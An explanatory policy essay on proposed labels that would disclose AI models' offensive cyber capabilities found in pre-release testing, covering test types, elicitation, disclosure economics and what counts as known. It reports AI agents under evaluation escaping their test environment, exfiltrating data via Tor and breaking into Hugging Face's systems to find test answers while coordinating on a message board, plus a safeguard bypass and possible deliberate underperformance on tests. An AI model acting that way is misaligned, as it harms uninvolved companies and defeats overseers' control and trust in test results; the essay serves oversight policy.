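# Labelling the known offensive capabilities of AI models before release

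## Offensive capabilities, testing before release, and the proposal to label them

Some AI models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws, and break into computer networks. Their developers often learn this before the public does because they test models before release. A proposed capability label would share these test results in a short, standard form, listing the offensive capabilities the developer found and the offensive tasks the model failed.

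In May 2025, the security researcher Alfonso De Gregorio proposed such labels in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*. He asked policymakers to "encourage or mandate clear labeling by developers" of any offensive capabilities or limitations they knew of from pre-release tests. The paper concerns open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, limit requests and withdraw it, but it cannot do this with copies that others have downloaded. De Gregorio noted that users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, far more cheaply than they could train one from scratch, and that investigators would struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. A label does not restore the developer's control, but it appeals here because the developer writes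 it while it can still decide whether to release the weights, and defenders can read it whatever later happens to the copies.

De Gregorio proposed the label in one sentence, in a list of incentives that also included tax credits and liability protection for developers who test carefully. He set no format, no threshold above which a capability would have to appear, and no method for checking the label, so a developer could comply with anything from a line of text to a hundred pages. Elsewhere in the paper he suggested tying release controls to capabilities demonstrated in rigorous tests, such as consistent success at writing attack code for critical flaws, and he wanted public institutes to build standard tests, but he connected neither idea to the label. His only comment on the recommendation was that nobody should be surprised when a model trained on the relevant literature can carry out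 offensive operations. If he is right, stating only that a model has offensive capabilities gives readers almost no information, and the useful part of a label is how much the model can do and under what conditions.

### What counts as an offensive capability

An offensive capability is anything a model can do, alone or with tools, that helps someone attack computer systems. Finding a flaw that nobody has reported is one example. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. One is a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker with no account run code on the machine over a network.

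Another example is writing an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Exploits can also target flaws that are already known. Greig reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) that Google's threat analysts think attackers may be using AI tools to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what a security update fixed, and attack customers who have not yet installed it. A third example is carrying an intrusion through a whole network, from the first scan to full control, without a person choosing each step.

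Defenders want most of these abilities too. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that whoever can identify a vulnerability can either exploit it or patch it. Readers therefore cannot tell from a capability label alone whether releasing the model does more harm than good.

AI-assisted flaw-finding grew sharply in 2026. Publicly disclosed flaws usually receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 new entries for the year by the morning of 14 November, about twice the 48,150 recorded in the whole of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which counts slightly differently, had already counted more than 100,000. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes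 most of the increase to people searching code with AI, though this is one firm's judgement.

In Anthropic's own programme to find software flaws, its models had generated 37,966 "candidates" by 2 November 2026. This figure counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched. VulnCheck was much more critical of the programme in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It could attribute only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting just two of them.

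Attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4% of all flaws, whoever found them, according to VulnCheck figures reported by KIberblick. If that share holds while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also roughly doubles. Google's narrower count rose too, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 between January and August 2026, according to Greig.

### From training to release

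A developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights on vast amounts of text and computer code. A model that has learned to write and debug software has learned much of what an attacker needs, so it can gain some skill at hacking without being taught it separately. Developers then train the model further to shape its behavior, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test for offensive capabilities at three points. They test before applying any safeguards, to find the most the model can do, and again afterwards, to see how far the safeguards reduce its harmful capabilities. They also test as close to release as possible, because late rounds of training can add capabilities that the earlier tests missed. For the first test, testers may use a helpful-only model, a version without the training and filters that make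 a model refuse, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

The developer next adds safeguards. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The developer then releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or as weights for download.

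A label would come after the last tests and before release, but much of its content would come from the earliest tests, when no safeguards hide what the model can do. These early results matter most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

Developers also use models before releasing them. They increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, and Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders have limited oversight of this. A requirement to label models only at release would not cover this earlier period.

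### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a knowledge quiz, a set of multiple-choice or open questions about attack techniques. De Gregorio's main evidence was that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, scored over 90% on a quiz from OCCULT, a set of offensive cyber tests by the American research organisation MITRE. He granted that multiple-choice tests have limits. A model can answer questions about an attack correctly and still fail to carry it out, and the questions may have been in its training data.

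In contained hacking exercises, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order.

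Testers also build simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of the AI Security Institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December 2026 that range was no longer hard enough. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title broke into it on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

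GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article also reports that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still strong evidence of ability, but weak evidence about what a member of the public could do with the released version or how the model would fare against defenders who respond.

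The last kind of test has no planted answer. Testers ask the model to find unknown flaws in real software. This comes closest to what an attacker would want, and the Frontier Model Forum found that nearly every member company treats the discovery of such flaws as a major warning sign. Scoring is slow because people have to check each result. By early November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. That rate measures whether the model was right more than whether its finds were useful, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

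### How effort changes the result

A test score depends on the model and on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out the most the model can do. Much of that effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a good scaffold, a model can run a command, read the error message and try something else, instead of only describing what it would do.

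AI models perform much better at cyber attacks when they are given more computing time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, compares seven models on two simulated networks at different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount to performance, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. Anyone who can pay for more tokens can get this improvement without extra skill.

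Test conditions matter most when a label reports a failure. The label should describe a limitation as an offensive task the model failed, and state the conditions of the test. For example, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, within 100 million tokens. The AI Security Institute warned against concluding that the model cannot attack industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, and the institute expected results to improve with a larger token budget.

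The limitation did not last long. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. This checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and the success rate on The Last Ones doubled to 6 in 10. The model's name had not changed, so a label would have to identify the exact version the developer tested.

### How a label differs from neighbouring documents and measures

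Large developers already publish system cards, which are often long reports on a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers cyber abilities, chemical and biological risks, automated AI research and the models' own conduct. A label would be much shorter, cover only offensive capabilities and limitations, and take the same form for every developer. It could summarise a system card and point to it for details.

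A label informs people about a model's capabilities but, unlike a safeguard, does not change what users can get out of it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A label based on tests without safeguards would list the same capabilities for both, so readers would also need to know which safeguards apply to each.

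A label differs from a licence, which is permission to release or use a model and which an authority can refuse. A government could require labels without gaining any power to block a release, so a developer could publish an alarming label and release the model the same day. De Gregorio raised licensing as a separate option, for access to especially sensitive components.

Incident reports describe events that have already happened. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the AI Security Institute detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute traced the traffic to an AI agent under evaluation and later published an account of the incident. A developer would write a label before any such incident, to describe what the model can do, whether or not it ever does it outside a test.

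## Why a label might be required and not only encouraged

De Gregorio asked governments to "encourage or mandate" labels and did not choose between the two. The choice depends on whether a label would reduce harm and on which developers would publish one voluntarily.

### What each reader could do with a label

Network defenders would benefit most from a label if it reached them before the model reached attackers. The label could warn, for example, that a forthcoming model can turn published security updates into working attacks within hours, though it would not name individual flaws, which maintainers learn about through separate reports. A hospital's IT team that normally installs updates monthly could respond to the warning by installing them daily and taking its oldest machines off the internet. The team gains no time to prepare if the developer publishes the label on release day.

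Defenders also need the capacity to act. Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers, which suggests that many maintainers already have more warnings than they can handle.

A company could learn about an AI model's offensive capabilities from its label, but choosing a less capable model would not protect the company, because attackers use whatever model suits them. One buyer's caution would mostly benefit others. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe an "action cycle" that a disclosure rule must complete to reduce a risk. Customers must see the information, understand it and change what they buy, and companies must then notice and make their products safer. Labels on offensive capabilities probably would not change what people buy, but they could change how people set a model up. For example, a bank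 that learns its new coding assistant can break into networks unaided might keep it away from the payment systems and log every command it runs.

If every developer reported abilities in the same form, a regulator could compare developers and track an ability over time. Suppose labels showed that open-weight models could do in March what only closed models could do the previous autumn. A government could then estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with a new ability, and set its own agencies' patching deadlines accordingly.

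Labels might also change what developers do before release. An engineer who has to sign a statement of what a model can do has a reason to test it earlier, and a manager who expects journalists to read the statement has a reason to finish the safeguards first.

### When silence looks bad

A government hardly needs to require labels if readers hold a missing label against the developer. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people respond to withheld information in this way. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

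Suppose that each developer's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own number, wants to look safe, and can stay silent but cannot lie. If only developers above 0.9 publish their numbers, readers will rate the silent ones at their average, 0.45. A developer at 0.8 then looks safer if it publishes, and so does every other silent developer above 0.45. Once they publish, the average of those still silent falls to about 0.23, so developers above 0.23 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even the least safe developer gains nothing from silence.

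*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) proposes an explanation for why managers withhold information in practice. In its model, some managers have nothing to report and cannot prove it. A developer that has never tested its model for offensive capabilities is in the same position, because readers canndistinguish it from one that tested its model and withheld a bad result. Untested models are of average safety as a group, so their presence leads readers to rate all unlabelled models as safer than they otherwise would, and developers with bad results can pass as untested by saying nothing.

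How many hide depends on how many have tested. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the general equation. A developer exactly at the cut-off, T, does equally well either way, so T must equal the average safety of all silent developers. If a share p of developers has not tested, the silent group contains that share, with an average of 0.5. It also contains the tested developers below T, who make up (1 − p)T of all developers and average T/2. Solving for T gives:

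T = √p / (1 + √p)

| Developers that have tested | Tested developers stay silent below | Silent developers, as a share of all | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | none |

The cut-off falls slowly as more developers test, because it depends on the square root of the untested share. If one developer in a hundred has not tested, the worst 9% of those that have can still hide their results. Hiding stops completely only when every developer has tested and readers know it, so a duty to test matters as much as a duty to disclose.

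A duty to test would not be enough by itself, however, because publishing a label can harm the developer. Rivals may learn something from it, or attackers may see which model to pick. In Smith's notes, if this harm is 0.1 on the same scale, developers below 0.2 stay silent even when everyone has tested.

Real readers are also more trusting than the theory assumes. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players withheld unfavourable information, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined a hygiene grading scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, which restaurants could choose whether to join. Only 58% of inspections led to a grade online, although an inspected restaurant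 could not claim ignorance of its own hygiene.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Some customers, such as military cyber units and firms that break into clients' systems with permission, want a model with strong offensive capabilities. A high score helps sell the model to them, so a developer serving these customers would publish strong results and hide weak ones, the reverse of the worked example.

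Many developers publish results that both customers and regulators will read. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm also makes an outsider more likely to harm it. In some outcomes of that model, the firm discloses only middling values. An AI developer in this position would publish results good enough to impress customers but withhold any that might prompt a regulator to step in, so readers would learn least about the most dangerous models.

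The models also assume that a firm either knows its result or doesn't, but an AI model can be tested more or less thoroughly. A developer could test with a tenth of the computing power that a determined attacker would buy, and truthfully report a weak result. A duty to test would therefore have to specify how much testing is required, and developers would have no duty to test beyond that limit. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two examples from American product law. Bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. A fixed token budget for offensive tests would have the same weakness, which would get worse as attackers' budgets grow.

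In most models of disclosure, the buyer who reads the disclosure also bears the risk, and so pays less for a risky product. But the victims of a cyberattack have usually bought nothing from the developer whose AI model the attacker used. Developers of dangerous AI models therefore lose fewer sales than the theory predicts, which strengthens the case for requiring a label.

### Whether a duty would discourage testing

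A developer that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to test. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that a duty to disclose makes testing less valuable to a firm, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and no longer attracts suspicion by not testing.

In the worked example, when half of developers have tested and nobody has to publish, readers rate an untested developer at 0.414. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so its rating averages 0.586, which is 0.172 higher than if it had not tested. If developers must disclose their test results, readers know that a silent developer has not tested and rate it at the average of 0.5. A developer that tests must then publish even a bad result, so its rating also averages 0.5, the same as if it had not tested.

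In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm with a duty to disclose can still profit from testing, because knowing its risk helps it choose a better price. But if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains only half of the information's value to society, so it tests too little. They found that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure could be better for society.

This objection is serious if developers only have to disclose what they find, but much weaker if they must also test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly regulate testing, though they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. AI developers also have commercial reasons to measure these skills, because customers pay for models that find and fix bugs, so they are unlikely to stop testing altogether. A more realistic worry is that they would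 put less effort into eliciting these skills, so that the results they have to publish look mild.

Polinsky and Shavell also give a reason to prefer a legal duty to a voluntary scheme. A private auditor cannot reliably certify that a firm does not know something. A government can demand documents and compel people to testify under oath, so it is more likely to find a result a developer has withheld.

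### Whether anyone would read the labels

Compulsory disclosure has a poor record when it relies on ordinary people reading what is disclosed. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen policies in the United States and elsewhere and concluded that such rules are often ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was frequently incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it was for. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that the whole technique has failed. According to Bubb's review of their work, they blame lawmakers for assuming that people want to make every important decision carefully for themselves, when most people would rather avoid deciding.

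Even the best-known success is now in doubt. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998, and a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected many more years of data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that illness then fell across the region. The original method detected the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

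Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but they acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison allows for the outbreak, so the restaurant grades are weak evidence for any new labelling scheme.

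Capability labels would be for security teams and regulators, who read technical documents as part of their job, and for journalists, who can explain them to others. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argues that disclosure works only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that supply it. Members of the public have no routine for vetting a chatbot, but a company that already has a checklist for approving new software could add a capability label to it.

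Disclosure can also work without many readers. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report breaches of drinking-water standards to their customers every year. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, compared matched suppliers before and after the requirement began, using national records from 1990 to 2001. Health-related violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least four years. There was little clear difference between suppliers that had to mail the report and those that only had to print it in a newspaper.

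Customer pressure is unlikely to explain this fall, because almost all of these suppliers are local monopolies and the effect did not vary with customers' income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely cause is that suppliers learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, although the researchers could not observe this directly.

Required disclosure also seems to change how companies behave in other industries. According to NBER's *Disclosure and Public Pressure Reduce Fracking-Related Pollution*, when American states made drilling companies disclose the chemicals they pumped underground, the companies changed their operations and water pollution fell by about 15% after two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026) describes interviews in which people who work for mutual funds said that having to write and update accurate disclosures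 brings in lawyers and sets routines that shape how a fund invests, whether or not savers read the result. These interviews are weaker evidence than the water records, since professionals have reason to believe their own paperwork matters.

Organisations that must report a measure can also manipulate it. Baker and colleagues note that earlier research found water suppliers timing or choosing their samples to avoid detecting a violation, and Baker and colleagues could not rule this out in their own data. Weil and colleagues report that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may let other aspects worsen or may discourage high-risk patients. An AI developer could similarly train its model to do badly on the listed tests while leaving its other offensive skills unchanged.

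Weil and colleagues also advise against disclosure rules where experts have no agreed measure, which may be the most awkward finding for capability labels. Tests of offensive capability go out of date within months, as simulated networks that no model could once break into become easy. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a government regulating advanced AI in such conditions could begin with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and write more detailed rules as its own expertise grows. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles are a particular problem for labels, because developers free to choose their own tests will produce labels that nobody can compare.

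### Who would bear the cost

Running a test can be cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 break-in shows. But it takes skilled people to build the simulated network, get the model to perform at its best and check whether suspected flaws are real, and a small developer may not have such people. These costs are fixed, so they are a heavier burden on a start-up than on a company with billions in revenue.

California's SB 53 deals with the problem by setting a lighter duty for smaller companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million after opposition. A developer below that threshold that trains a very large model still has to publish a short report, but it covers items such as the model's release date, languages and intended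 uses, none of which shows whether the model can break into a network.

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, because a small company can release a highly capable open-weight model. A fairer way to limit the burden on small developers would be to have a public institute run the tests, or to require a quick first test for every model and the expensive tests only for those that score high on it.

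### Safe harbours, purchasing rules and tax credits

Governments could also make labelling worthwhile without making it compulsory. De Gregorio suggested a liability safe harbour, which protects a developer from certain lawsuits if it follows good practice in testing, transparency and release. This would address a reasonable fear that a victim's lawyer could use a label in court as a dated record that the developer knew what its model could do. A narrow safe harbour might only stop a label from being used as proof of fault, so victims could still sue over how the developer released the model.

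Legal protection is worth little to a developer that does not expect lawsuits. Attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model, so the developers De Gregorio most wanted to persuade may have the least to fear from lawsuits. A broad safe harbour could also weaken firms' motive to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell show that when firms must pay for harm regardless of fault, and customers can reduce that harm by taking precautions, firms have a motive to disclose even bad results, because careful customers save them money. A label that ended the firm's liability altogether would remove that motive.

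A government could require labels through its purchasing rules by refusing to buy any model without one and specifying the tests and format in its contracts. Developers that want those contracts would gain nothing by passing off a tested model as untested, because the government would reject an untested model just as it would a badly rated one. Large suppliers might then use the same label for all their customers. The rule would have little effect on developers that give their weights away, or on foreign developers that sell nothing to that government.

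Tax credits and grants directly reduce the cost of testing. They suit small developers best, and a grant is more useful than a credit to a start-up that has no profits to tax. De Gregorio proposed both but offered no evidence of how developers would respond. If the government subsidised testing alone, developers could take the money and hide what they found, so the government would have to withhold the money until the label was public. Even then, a developer with an alarming result could decline the money and keep the result secret.

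## When a capability counts as known

De Gregorio's proposal covers only the offensive capabilities and limitations that a developer already knows about, and developers could disagree in good faith about what that includes. Suppose a model broke into a test network once in ten attempts, using a scaffold that another company had built, and only a junior engineer read the log. Whether the developer "knows" of the capability depends on whether the claim concerns the model alone or with its scaffold, how much elicitation the testers used, how often the attack worked, what people could already do without the model, and who in the company had seen the result.

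### The model or the system around it

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much of a system's success was due to the model inside it. They planted nine flaws, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines, and built a pipeline to find them. The pipeline combined a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, with a search for suspicious code patterns, a hand-made collection of inputs designed to crash the program, and a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

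The researchers then removed the hand-made parts and ran the same model on the same program. It produced no input that triggered any of the nine flaws. It cited the right line of source code for two of them and named the right kind of flaw for only one. Even in the full pipeline, another component had already caught the one flaw credited to the model.

As the researchers acknowledge, the perfect score means little by itself, because they had refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. The gap between nine and zero is much better evidence, because the model and the program stayed the same. A developer that wrote "finds 9 of 9 flaws" on this model's label would credit the model with work that ordinary software did.

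Scaffolds also matter for much stronger models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system by Liu and colleagues that searches automatically for better scaffolds. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, one model scored from about 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how people build AI agents, found narrower ranges on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, and GPT-5 between 33.9% and 49.6%. The survey compares published results rather than running a controlled experiment, and command-line tasks are not attacks. But if a scaffold can change a score by 18 points, two developers with equally capable models could publish very different labels.

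A quiz avoids this problem because the model answers without a scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on the quiz in *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter et al., 2025), and no scaffold contributed to that score. But a quiz doesn't test whether a model can discover what software a target runs, notice that a command has failed, or decide what to try next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly criticises benchmarks built from isolated tasks for leaving out the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way each step depends on earlier ones. A person with a search engine could also look up many of the quiz answers, so a high score doesn't show that the model adds anything.

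A developer could run each practical task twice, once with its best scaffold and once with a plain one, and report both results. Readers would then see what the whole system can do and roughly how much of that comes from the model.

### How hard the developer tried

Riegler and colleagues describe a developer's test result as a lower bound, because somebody with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more out of the model than the developer did with its own prompts, tools and budget. AgentFlow, for example, ran an open-weight model on 192 processors for a week and kept improving the scaffold. It found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser in public use. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's isolation from the rest of the computer. A developer that had tested the same model with an ordinary scaffold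 might not have discovered this capability.

A statement of known capability can therefore only set a minimum. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds and to disclose how they elicited the capabilities. They accept that this complicates their own scepticism about relying on restrictions on individual models, because restricting access is a reasonable precaution if a developer cannot put an upper limit on what others will get out of a model. The lack of an upper limit also makes some labels ambiguous. A label listing three successful attacks is informative even if the testers missed a fourth, but "no known offensive capabilities" could mean either that the model is harmless or that the testing was inadequate.

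### How often the attack has to work

A developer should not wait for consistent success before counting a capability as known. Claude Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. If a capability counted as known only when it worked more than half the time, neither model's label would have included this one.

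An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model that gets stuck once often gets stuck again in the same place. A failed attempt on a defended network may also alert the defenders. These are good reasons to publish the number of attempts and successes, but not to leave the capability off the label.

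Ten attempts also give a very rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The institute's figures therefore don't show that Mythos Preview was better at this task than GPT-5.5.

A recorded success also has to be real. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to get harmful instructions out of each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge scored 40% of the attempts on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read all of those responses and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often counted Claude's refusals as successes when they were laid out in the requested format. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The researcher worked alone and kept no record of individual decisions, but automated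 graders using a different scoring method also found GPT-4o much worse. A developer that published the judge's scores unchecked would have reported a weakness that Claude did not show.

### What people could already do

A capability matters less if attackers already have it. The baseline is what the same person could achieve with only public tools or older models, and a control group is the best way to measure it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half its participants access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half none. The AI tools generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack.

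That result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. The baseline also changes, because once a model is public, it becomes one of the existing tools against which testers should compare the next model.

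In June 2026, the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models, and a dispute over baselines followed. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on the public Fable and fewer on the restricted Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

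On 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

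Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, thought that the bypass was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

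The government gave a less detailed account. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). According to CyberScoop, officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

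Anthropic's comparison does not fully resolve that worry. It is strong evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report needed no special ability, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But tasks that every model can do cannot show how much more a bypass might let a model do on harder ones. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Fable uses the same underlying model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

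The government lifted the order on 30 June, after federal researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses with other companies, and one criterion is how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do. If Anthropic's launch documents had listed the flaw-finding tasks that older public models could already do, officials could at least have checked Amazon's finding against the list before issuing the order.

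### When a model misbehaves during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. It had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could measure the most they could do. On 8 July, AI agents running on these models got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

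The agents' break-in at a company was certainly evidence of what they could do, but it was not obviously a test result, because nobody had asked them to do it. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the offensive capabilities seen in simulated networks carry over to real ones.

The break-in was also more informative than the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. A label based on scores alone would have listed these tasks as limitations. It could also have left out the developer's most important finding, which was that agents stuck on these tasks were breaking into a real company.

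Conduct like this is harder to report than a score. There was no fixed number of attempts and no comparison with older models. The agents had also pooled their work, so a single copy of the model might have made no progress. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can tell a model to break into a company even if it wouldn't do so on its own initiative. A capability label should therefore describe what the agents managed to do and under what conditions, and leave why they did it to an incident report.

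METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has suggested what investigators should establish after an AI agent misbehaves. According to The Decoder, METR's list includes which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Those facts would also make up most of a label entry.

### Who in the company knew

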